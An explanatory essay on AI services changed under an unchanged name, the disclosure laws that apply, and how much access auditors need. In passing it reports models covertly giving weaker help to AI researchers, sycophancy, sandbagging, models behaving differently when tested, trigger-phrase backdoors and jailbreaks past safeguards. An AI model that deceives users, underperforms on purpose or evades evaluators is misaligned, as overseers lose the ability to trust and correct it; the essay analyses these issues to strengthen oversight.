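The exception concerned requests for help with building advanced AI models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, under which these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, slightly adjusting the model's weights, or using "steering vectors", which shift the model's intermediate values in a chosen direction. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

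Researchers and developers objected within hours. Few requests were affected, but a researcher who made one of them could have spent a week testing a poor design without knowing that the model had withheld help. If the model had openly refused, she would have asked someone else. A label naming the model would not have helped, because the reply did come from Fable 5.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, with few false alarms, and quick to release. Anthropic called the choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. By 11 June it had revised the system card so that these requests, too, would visibly fall back to an Opus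 model.

Fable 5's service continued to change under the same name. The US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June, after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew it until 1 July. It returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases but, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a better biology classifier reduced fallbacks on biology questions by about 85 per cent. By then, those fallbacks went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Someone who asked Fable 5 to interpret a blood test might therefore have got an answer from Opus 4.8 in June and from Fable 5 itself in August. Anthropic announced each of these changes, but the name that programs used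 to request the model, "claude-fable-5", stayed the same.

### Why companies do it

Companies most often cite safety as their reason for switching models, and safety can depend partly on speed. When OpenAI found that its April 2025 update was encouraging people's worst impulses, it would have made little sense to keep the update running until every user agreed to a replacement. Similarly, Anthropic could block the method the Amazon researchers had found without asking customers to change their programs.

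Companies also make such changes to reduce costs and waiting times. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks before acting, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. A message in the tool explained the new default, and users could change the setting. Most kept the new default, but many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change after about a month. Goldman describes the changes to Claude Code that spring as rolled out quietly, which is not quite accurate for this one, since the tool displayed a message about it. But people can read a notice about a new default and still not connect it with the worse answers they get a week later.

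A single name is also simpler. Most people don't want to choose between dated versions before asking for a recipe, and a company that maintains one current model can fix a mistake for everyone at once, though everyone also gets the same mistakes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

These are good reasons for changing a model without asking each customer first, but much weaker reasons for not telling customers, since a company can make an urgent repair or save money and publish a dated note about it the same day. Secrecy helps only with the worry that people will probe a safeguard, and that worry is a better reason to withhold the filter's details than to hide the fact that it was triggered.

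### What customers can have instead

For businesses, the main alternative is a fixed snapshot. The hospital can request a dated version, test the next one on its old notes, and move when it is satisfied. Companies eventually retire old models to free up machines. In July 2023, after complaints from programmers, OpenAI extended support for the March snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 until at least June 2024. People who use a chat app usually cannot choose a snapshot.

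Change logs reach more people, and all 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored had one. A useful entry for the hospital would give the date, the old and new versions, and the kinds of task on which their replies differ. If the company wrote only "various improvements", the hospital's staff would know to test the service again, but not what to test.

Customers can sometimes control the switching. Users of Anthropic's API can name up to three substitute models, so the hospital could allow only models it has already tested. If it leaves the choice to Anthropic, the label on each reply shows which model answered, but the company does not publish its default substitutes for each model in advance.

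Even a hospital that used all of these would keep only part of the service constant. A dated snapshot identifies the weights, but the filters, hidden instructions, precision and hardware can still change. Anthropic says it holds its different hardware platforms to "strict equivalence standards". To rely on those standards, the hospital would need to know how much difference they allow and whether a missing dose would count as too much.

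## When a hidden model change must be disclosed

OpenAI promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT, and Anthropic labelled the replies of substitute models, but both presented this as company policy. Whether the law requires a company to tell anyone about a hidden change depends on what changed, where the customers are and what the company has promised them. The resulting rules have large gaps, and one possible explanation is that the double meaning of "transparent" has confused the people who wrote them:

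1. "Transparent" can mean unnoticeable or open to scrutiny.
2. People who write rules, buy AI services or sell them sometimes slide from one meaning to the other.
3. When they do, the rule requires, or the seller delivers, something other than what the writer or buyer intended.
4. So the double meaning distorts disclosure rules and audit requirements.

The two meanings could be confused in a contract. A hospital's lawyer might write, "All model updates must be transparent to clinical staff", meaning that staff must be told about every update. The supplier's engineers might read this as a promise that staff will notice nothing, and replace the model overnight without telling anyone. Both sides could say they kept to the contract. Similarly, an auditor promised "transparent access to the model" might expect to see the weights but receive only a connection that passes her queries through unaltered.

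The first step is true, but the second is a claim about what people have done, and there seems to be no documented example of it in a statute, technical standard, tender or consultation response. Turilli and Floridi warned of the danger but gave no example. ISO and IEC use "transparency" in both senses, but in separate standards, each with its own definition. The AI Act and California's SB 53 use it in the governance sense and list what companies must disclose, so no company could comply by making its changes harder to notice.

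The slide may still happen, because most contracts are private and a misunderstanding that two people settle over the phone leaves no record. Sellers also have a reason to prefer "transparent" to "invisible", because "invisible" sounds less honest. A careful buyer would avoid "transparent" and write "the supplier must notify us".

The third step is also weak when applied to legislation. Whether a company must act after a change depends on the phrases "substantial modification" in the AI Act and "substantially modified version" in SB 53, not on the word "transparent". If legislators replaced that word with "publicly documented" throughout both laws, the same changes would trigger the same duties.

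Some people assume that a change nobody will notice is not worth announcing, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. They misjudge which changes matter, and they can do so even when they know that "transparency" has two meanings.

A better explanation for the gaps is that legislators wrote rules for products that mostly stay the same after they go on sale, but companies keep changing AI services without renaming them. If so, the gaps would exist whatever word the laws used. The details below support this explanation, except that the name itself has little legal importance. The laws attach duties to a trained model or an assessed system, while customers rely on the whole service, including its router, filters and hidden instructions.

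### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale in the EU, its developer must show in a "conformity assessment" that it meets the AI Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, defines a substantial modification as a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. After such a change, the system needs a new assessment, even if the organisation that already has it remains its only user.

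This definition does not depend on whether users can notice the change. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, lists a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of what may require a new assessment. Engineers would call a switch of operating system transparent if every result stayed the same. The Act's drafters included such changes anyway, so the computing sense probably did not mislead them.

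A new assessment does not itself notify customers of a change. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, developers of most listed high-risk systems, including hiring systems, carry out the assessment without an outside body. It also exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release from a new assessment, if the developer determined the changes in advance and documented them. The instructions for customers must describe planned changes, so an employer might read in 2028 that its ranking software will learn from new applications every month. But the employer might not be told when a particular month's update changed the rankings.

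CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, finds the Act "largely silent" on how companies that supply, modify and use a system should tell each other about modifications. In one example, a retailer buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The vendor later replaces the software's general-purpose model with a newer one, and this significantly affects the software's accuracy. Whether the replacement is a substantial modification depends partly on what the vendor anticipated in the original assessment. A vendor that described possible changes broadly therefore has more freedom to make them later, within the limits of the original risk assessment.

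Another example shows why customers may need a notice even when a change is not substantial. A hospital uses AI systems from several vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another monitors vital signs on the ward and alerts a nurse sooner for patients with a high estimate. The maker of the risk system retrains it on more recent patients, as its plan allowed, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. Suppose a 78-year-old who would have counted as high-risk now falls into a lower class. The ward system will wait longer before alerting a nurse, although nobody has changed it and its maker tested it with the old estimates. CERRE concludes that the update would probably not be a substantial modification if judged on its own. The maker of the risk system may not know that the ward system exists, so the hospital is best placed to spot the problem. It can do so only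 if it knows the date of the update.

Minor updates can also add up to a substantial modification, and CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check for this. It recommends leaving routine updates outside the regime. Apple and Microsoft, which were among the companies that gave support or input to CERRE's series, would benefit from that recommendation, but the periodic check would add to their work.

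These rules do not bind anyone yet, because they depend on the postponed high-risk requirements. The Digital Omnibus left the definition of substantial modification unchanged. Systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers further units of the same "type and model" as long as the design stays the same. This suits machines made in identical copies better than online services. A new model behind an old name would plausibly be a significant change of design, but this is not stated in the Omnibus. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

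### When a model counts as new

Most general-purpose assistants fall outside this regime because nobody has assessed them for a particular high-risk purpose, so there is no baseline to compare a change with. The Act's preamble says that the models behind them may be modified "into new models" but does not say how much modification makes a model new.

In April 2025 the AI Office proposed rules for when a change creates a new model, covering both the original developer and other companies that modify the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The final version, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is much more lenient towards the original developer. It treats everything the original developer does after the main training run, before or after release, as part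 of the same model's lifecycle and never as a new model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick.

Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for a new one if the change is significant enough. A change usually qualifies if it used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁵. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, the second company's duties cover only its modification.

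A threshold based on computing power is easy to state but is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o presumably took a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the model, yet it made the model markedly worse for many users. The AI Office has acknowledged that computing power is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

A developer that retrains its own model must still keep its documents for authorities and business customers up to date. These customers can therefore learn about the current model, but maintaining a description is different from announcing what changed and when. Enforcement has also been gentle. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected to continue them after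 its formal powers began in August 2026.

EU consumer law comes closer to requiring a notice. Under the 2019 directive on digital content and digital services, a company that changes a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it up to standard must clearly inform the consumer. The contract must also allow the change and give a valid reason for it. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must give notice reasonably in advance, and the consumer can usually cancel. The directive applies these rules without defining an AI model. But it protects only consumers, so a hospital would have to negotiate similar terms.

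### California's two tests

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025), a developer must publish a "transparency report" before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

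The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain, in their published safety frameworks, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a report. Each company can therefore set its own threshold, but outsiders can read it and complain if the company ignores it.

Customers may also learn little about the change from the report. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report must include the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces and its intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A hospital could read this information and still not know whether the new version omits more doses than the old one.

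California's AB 2013, which has also applied since January 2026, has a clearer test. It requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, and to do so again before they release a substantial modification to the public. The law defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that "materially changes" the system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. That is close to what a customer would want to know about, because it covers changes in how the system behaves. But the developer only has to publish information about the data, such as its source and whether it includes personal information. If a change makes the service worse without using new training data, the developer might therefore have to publish again, but with the same document as before.

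### Approving changes in advance

Makers of AI-based medical devices want to improve them regularly, but a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for every improvement would be slow. Since 2022, US law has let a maker submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the planned changes without another submission.

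Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it every three months and release a new version only if it detects at least 90 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The maker could release a version that met this threshold without a new review. It would need a new review to make the software detect tumours as well, because the plan covered only strokes.

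The AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes, but the FDA approach gives outsiders a larger role because the agency reviews the plan. The guidance also asks makers to explain how they will tell users about updates, and the law allows the FDA to require updated labelling and notices if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The scheme therefore treats approving a change and telling people about it as separate matters. The hospital's summarising service would benefit only if it counted as a medical device, and many administrative tools do not.

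### When a name is a promise

US deception law has no special test for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A company can therefore change a service without deceiving anyone, as long as the change doesn't make something it said or implied misleading.

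Whether a company must disclose a hidden model change depends largely on what the model's name implies. If a company sells access under an alias such as "our latest model", customers should expect the model to change. If it charges for a particular model and secretly lets a cheaper one answer, the name is misleading. Labeling the substitute's replies would make it much harder to show that the company deceived customers. Running the named model at lower precision is a harder case. The company could truthfully say that it is serving the named model, but customers might reasonably expect the model to perform as well as it did in the advertised tests.

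yam News' *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese report on AI models that do not match their names, says that the FTC's principles may apply if companies bury such practices in their documentation and set defaults that disadvantage users. It gives the example of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. According to the report, OpenRouter could send requests to lower-precision versions by default, and users had to opt out. The report cites no case in which the FTC or a court has ruled on such a default, so this is an argument about how the law might apply.

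The same report notes that warranty law may offer little help because access to a model usually counts as a service, not goods, so the wording of the contract matters more. It also notes that courts may ask a party to identify the system that produced a piece of electronic evidence. A lawyer who used an AI tool with a router may be unable to say which model, version or precision generated the document.

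### One assistant, five changes

A hypothetical assistant called Ada shows how these rules apply together. Its developer trained Ada's model itself, using more than 10²⁶ operations, and is large enough for SB 53's heavier duties. It sells Ada in the EU and California, along with a version that ranks job applicants, which will be high-risk under the AI Act. Over a year, the developer retrains the model, adds a router, lowers the numerical precision, edits the hidden instructions and moves everything to new hardware. Ada keeps its name throughout, and the developer planned none of these changes in its conformity assessment.

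| Change | AI Act, hiring version (from December 2027) | AI Act, general-purpose model | SB 53 | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | New assessment if compliance is affected, for example because rankings become less accurate for one group | Still the same model, but its documents need updating | New report if the model is "substantially modified", which the law does not define | New data documents if performance changes materially |
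| New router | Unclear; more likely if applicants reach a model that nobody assessed | No duty if the models stay the same | Probably no duty if each model already has a report | Unclear; an "other update" may count even without new data |
| Lower precision | New assessment only if accuracy or reliability suffers enough to affect compliance | Still the same model; unclear whether the documents must mention it | Unclear whether rounded weights make a "modified version" | Only if performance changes materially |
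| Edited hidden instructions | Unclear; CERRE suggests that instructions which unlock new capabilities could count | Probably no duty | Probably no duty, because the model is the same | Unclear, as for the router |
| Hardware move | Only if it affects compliance; the preamble mentions a change of operating system | Probably no duty | Probably no duty | Only if performance changes materially |

Most of the uncertainty is about changes to the router, the precision and the instructions. These changes can affect Ada's answers as much as retraining does, but the model rules and SB 53 focus on training. AB 2013 is broader because it covers the whole system or service, but the documentation it requires is about data.

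No duty in the table requires sending Ada's customers a dated description of the change. The consumer directive could require something similar for individuals in the EU if the change goes beyond ordinary upkeep. Deception law could apply to any of the five changes, depending on what the developer had said about Ada. If the developer's website promised that "every answer comes from our largest model", the router would make that promise false from the first day.

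Developers often test a new version by giving it to a random selection of users and comparing the results with the old one. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE finds it unclear whether such a comparison within an existing service counts as research or as releasing a modified system. If Ada's developer tried its retrained model on 5 per cent of employers for a month, some applicants could receive rankings from a version that had not yet been through a new assessment.

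### Would notices do more harm than good?

If Ada's developer had to announce all five changes, and every later one, customers might stop reading the announcements. This is a good objection to pop-up messages, especially for people who only want a recipe, but a much weaker one to a public log that customers or their software can read. The hospital's IT manager could have the log trigger tests automatically and tell doctors only if the results changed. The log should describe likely effects as well as settings, so that customers can connect a change with the answers they get.

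Notices could also help attackers, particularly if they describe safety filters. But a developer can say that it replaced a filter on 1 July, and that some harmless programming questions may now fail, without revealing what triggers the new filter. Anthropic published roughly this much when it returned Fable 5 to the market. SB 53 similarly lets developers redact their safety frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If even disclosing that a repair was made would point attackers to a weakness, a rule could let the developer delay the notice until the danger has passed.

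Urgent repairs are a stronger reason not to require approval than not to require notice, since a rule could let companies log a repair a day or two after making it. CERRE worries that a broad reading of "substantial modification" would discourage companies from improving their systems, but its concern is with repeated assessments rather than notice.

The most serious objection is that the duty to disclose should depend on risk rather than visibility. A harmless cache may be invisible, but so may a fault that gives patients the wrong dose, and a change of tone that everyone notices may be harmless. The objection is correct that visibility should not trigger the duty. Developers are also poor judges of what users will notice, and some changes that nobody could notice still matter, such as moving patients' data to another country.

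Risk is a sensible trigger for a new assessment or approval, but the developer of a general-purpose service often cannot judge the risk of a change because it does not know how customers use the service. CERRE observes that a company with many customers may find it difficult or impossible to monitor all their uses. The layout change that would empty the hospital's drug chart is trivial for most users of a summarising service, so the developer would see no risk in it. The hospital would see the risk at once if it knew about the change.

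Notices therefore need a simpler trigger than risk. A rule could require developers to log every deliberate change to the weights, routing, precision, hidden instructions or filters, whether or not they can predict the consequences. Moves to different hardware are more frequent and usually harmless, so the rule could cover only those that change where data goes or make a measurable difference in the developer's own tests. Ada's developer would then have to log its first four changes, and the fifth only if it met one of those conditions.

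## What auditors can learn from the interface and from the internals

A change log helps customers only if it is accurate, and most customers have to trust the developer on that. An auditor can check the log if the developer gives her enough access. A contract that requires only that a system be "transparent to auditors" doesn't settle how much access is enough, even if both sides use "transparent" in its governance sense, because it doesn't specify what she is supposed to find out.

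### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits by what the auditor can access. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, and gives the auditor the model's replies plus some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. The paper defines white-box access to include the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes) and its gradients, which show how small changes to an input or a weight would change the output. It uses "outside-the-box" access to mean access to information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system. In practice, this often includes interviews with staff.

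The table applies these to the hospital's summarising service.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question she can answer | A question she cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Replies to inputs she chooses | How often does the service omit a dose from 1,000 test notes? | Does some phrase she hasn't tried make it omit every dose? |
| Partial outputs (grey-box) | Replies and token probabilities | When it wrote "5 mg", how close did it come to "50 mg"? | Which calculations inside the model made the two so close? |
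| Full internals (white-box) | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to retrain the model | Can brief retraining bring back an ability that safety training suppressed? | Did the developer leave a bad test result out of its report? |
| Documents and staff (outside-the-box) | Training data, test records, source code and interviews | Did the developer test the model on notes about patients who speak little English? | Does the model do as well on this hospital's notes as on the developer's tests? |

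An auditor can have the last kind of access without any of the others, or have all the weights but no test records. Casper and colleagues put source code in the last group because the code that trains or runs a model is separate from the weights. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis she likes on the model but cannot copy the weights. She can use almost all the techniques she could use if she held the weights, with less risk that someone steals the model.

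### Why queries may miss the problem

Casper and colleagues start from the fact that a model has too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Suppose somebody has planted a backdoor in a model, so that it misbehaves whenever a prompt contains three particular words in a particular order. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion such sequences. An auditor who tries a million at random has a 1 in 125 million chance of finding the right one. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs matter. Casper and colleagues cite research in which ordinary tests missed backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). An auditor with access to the model's gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a bad reply. This makes the search much more efficient, though it may still fail.

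Queries also test all the parts of a system at once. A service may refuse a dangerous request because the model is safe or because a filter stopped the request before it reached the model. The auditor sees the same refusal in both cases, but in the second, someone who gets past the filter can still get a dangerous answer.

The results also depend on who chose the queries. A developer who knows the test queries can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. Casper and colleagues add that explanations of a model's decisions are often unreliable when they are based only on its outputs.

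They then list what auditors can do with other kinds of access. By briefly retraining a model, an auditor can look for harmful abilities it doesn't normally display. With the training data and records, she can trace a problem to a decision the developer made and choose better queries.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" reviews technical research but doesn't compare audits of the same system done with different access. The review shows that some failures are hard to find without certain techniques, and that many of those techniques need more than queries. It doesn't show how often an auditor with the weights would reach a different verdict. The paper concludes, more modestly than its title suggests, that white-box and outside-the-box access allow "substantially more scrutiny", and that auditors should disclose what access they had. Auditors should do this even when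 an audit needs only queries, because readers cannot judge a clean result without knowing what the auditor was able to examine.

Later work strengthens the case for access to reasoning and documents in particular. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that some outside testers could read models' chains of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. According to OpenAI, this let them identify cases of "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test) that might not have been visible otherwise.

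The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) found a mistake in a company's documents that querying the model could not have revealed. It was reviewing Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because its own tests of the model's behaviour suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research.

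Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, objects in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that companies have usually let outsiders test only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months. Some risks also depend on whether the company monitors all those uses, and a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo was seeking earlier access for itself, but the example supports its point about timing.

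### When outcomes are enough

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every informative audit needs at least black-box access, because querying a system provides concrete evidence about that particular system. The same test works whatever the system's internals, and a company takes less risk by answering queries than by handing over its model. The paper goes too far when it describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and the audited version may not be the one customers get.

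Even so, an auditor who wants to know how a model behaves usually has to run it. Nobody can yet read a model's billions of weights and work out which doses it will miss, so an auditor with full white-box access would still test it on notes.

She would also need the means to use her access. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it tested how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm. It asked outside experts to review these experiments rather than repeat them, because few organisations outside the major AI companies had the necessary infrastructure and expertise. OpenAI changed the experiments in response to their comments. For this question, a description of the method was more useful to the experts than the weights would have been.

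In 2021, while lobbying over a draft of the AI Act, Google claimed there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, and "always" is certainly wrong. But some claims, including some about hiring, concern only outcomes.

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. For a tool that accepts or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the proportion of the group that the tool selects by the highest proportion selected from any group.

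Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply to a company, and its tool selects 120 of the women and 300 of the men. The selection rates are 30 and 50 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. To calculate the ratio, the auditor needs only the records of who applied and whom the tool selected. The tool's weights would not help, because they contain no record of who applied.

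The ratio doesn't explain the difference, however. Suppose the applicants were seeking two kinds of job:

| Job | Women selected | Men selected | Selection rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 270 of 450 | 60% |
| Office | 60 of 300 | 30 of 150 | 20% |
| Total | 120 of 400 | 300 of 600 | 30% for women, 50% for men |

Within each job, the tool selects women and men at the same rate, so the ratio is 1. The overall ratio is 0.6 because most of the women applied for the job that was harder to get. To discover this, the auditor needs one more column from the employer's records, showing which job each person applied for, but doesn't need to look inside the tool.

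If the gap remained within each job, the auditor could investigate by querying the tool, for example by resubmitting 100 rejected CVs with any career breaks removed. If the tool accepted 30 of them, she would know that it penalises career breaks, which could disadvantage women. She would need other access to find out whether the developer knew about the penalty, or whether the tool infers applicants' sex from their hobbies. The law's calculation covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would miss a tool that rejects everyone over 50. More access to the internals would reveal this only if somebody checked for age bias.

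### What European law lets authorities see

The AI Act has different access rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Article 74 entitles national authorities to a high-risk system's documentation and the data the developer used to train and test it. The developer may have to provide these through an API, so an interface can give authorities access to training data as well as let them query a model. They can request source code only as a last resort.

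Article 92 lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power if the developer's documents leave doubt about compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The AI Office may request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

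Neither article mentions weights, which is an awkward omission because auditors can't tell from source code what a model learned. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to cover weights, or at least analysis of them on the developer's own machines. But a developer could dispute this, and the Act would have been clearer if it had listed the kinds of access separately.

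The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily, is more specific about outside evaluators. Under its safety chapter, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess any model with systemic risk, unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. After release, they must give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both. By comparing the two versions, an evaluator can tell what the safeguards contribute, which she could not do by querying the public service alone. The code does not require signatories to give these evaluators the weights.

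### Evaluators inside the companies

The evaluators with the most access in 2026 got it by agreement with the companies. In November 2025, OpenAI still required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the chains of thought. Anthropic and OpenAI then promised in September to let evaluators work inside their companies.

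Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators would instead see the information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

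The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

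METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Outsiders can track a company's test scores from one model to the next, but they could not have made this estimate from the models alone, even with the weights. The estimate requires knowing how many people and how much computing power the company used, and how its researchers worked.

On the same day, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic controlled the redactions, but this did not prevent METR from publishing its disagreement.

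OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

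Goodfire's work deals most directly with internals, since its researchers will analyse what happens inside the models. But the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Giving an outside organisation white-box access therefore doesn't guarantee that the public learns more.

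Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms of access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' chains of thought. They can also review selected internal tests and many records of earlier ones. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is not accepting payment. It cannot publish results about unreleased models, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

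OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programmes, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The critics are right that this falls short of Altman's promise, but assessors can still learn more this way than outsiders could from queries.

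Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so that readers at least know where evidence is missing.

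METR had a similar right at Anthropic, and used it to disclose that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anyone with the figures from the hiring audit can recalculate the ratio of 0.6, but readers of METR's report have to trust its judgement on evidence they cannot see. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a particular problem when assessing the risk that people lose control of AI, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring it. An auditor can certify a company's accounts privately because accountants broadly agree on how to check them, but when experts still disagree about what the evidence means, they need to see it themselves.

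Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in November 2026. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information could help other developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report, but not to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. His request is reasonable and resembles the Court of Justice's solution for trade secrets in credit scoring, which was to show them to an authority that could decide how much to pass on.

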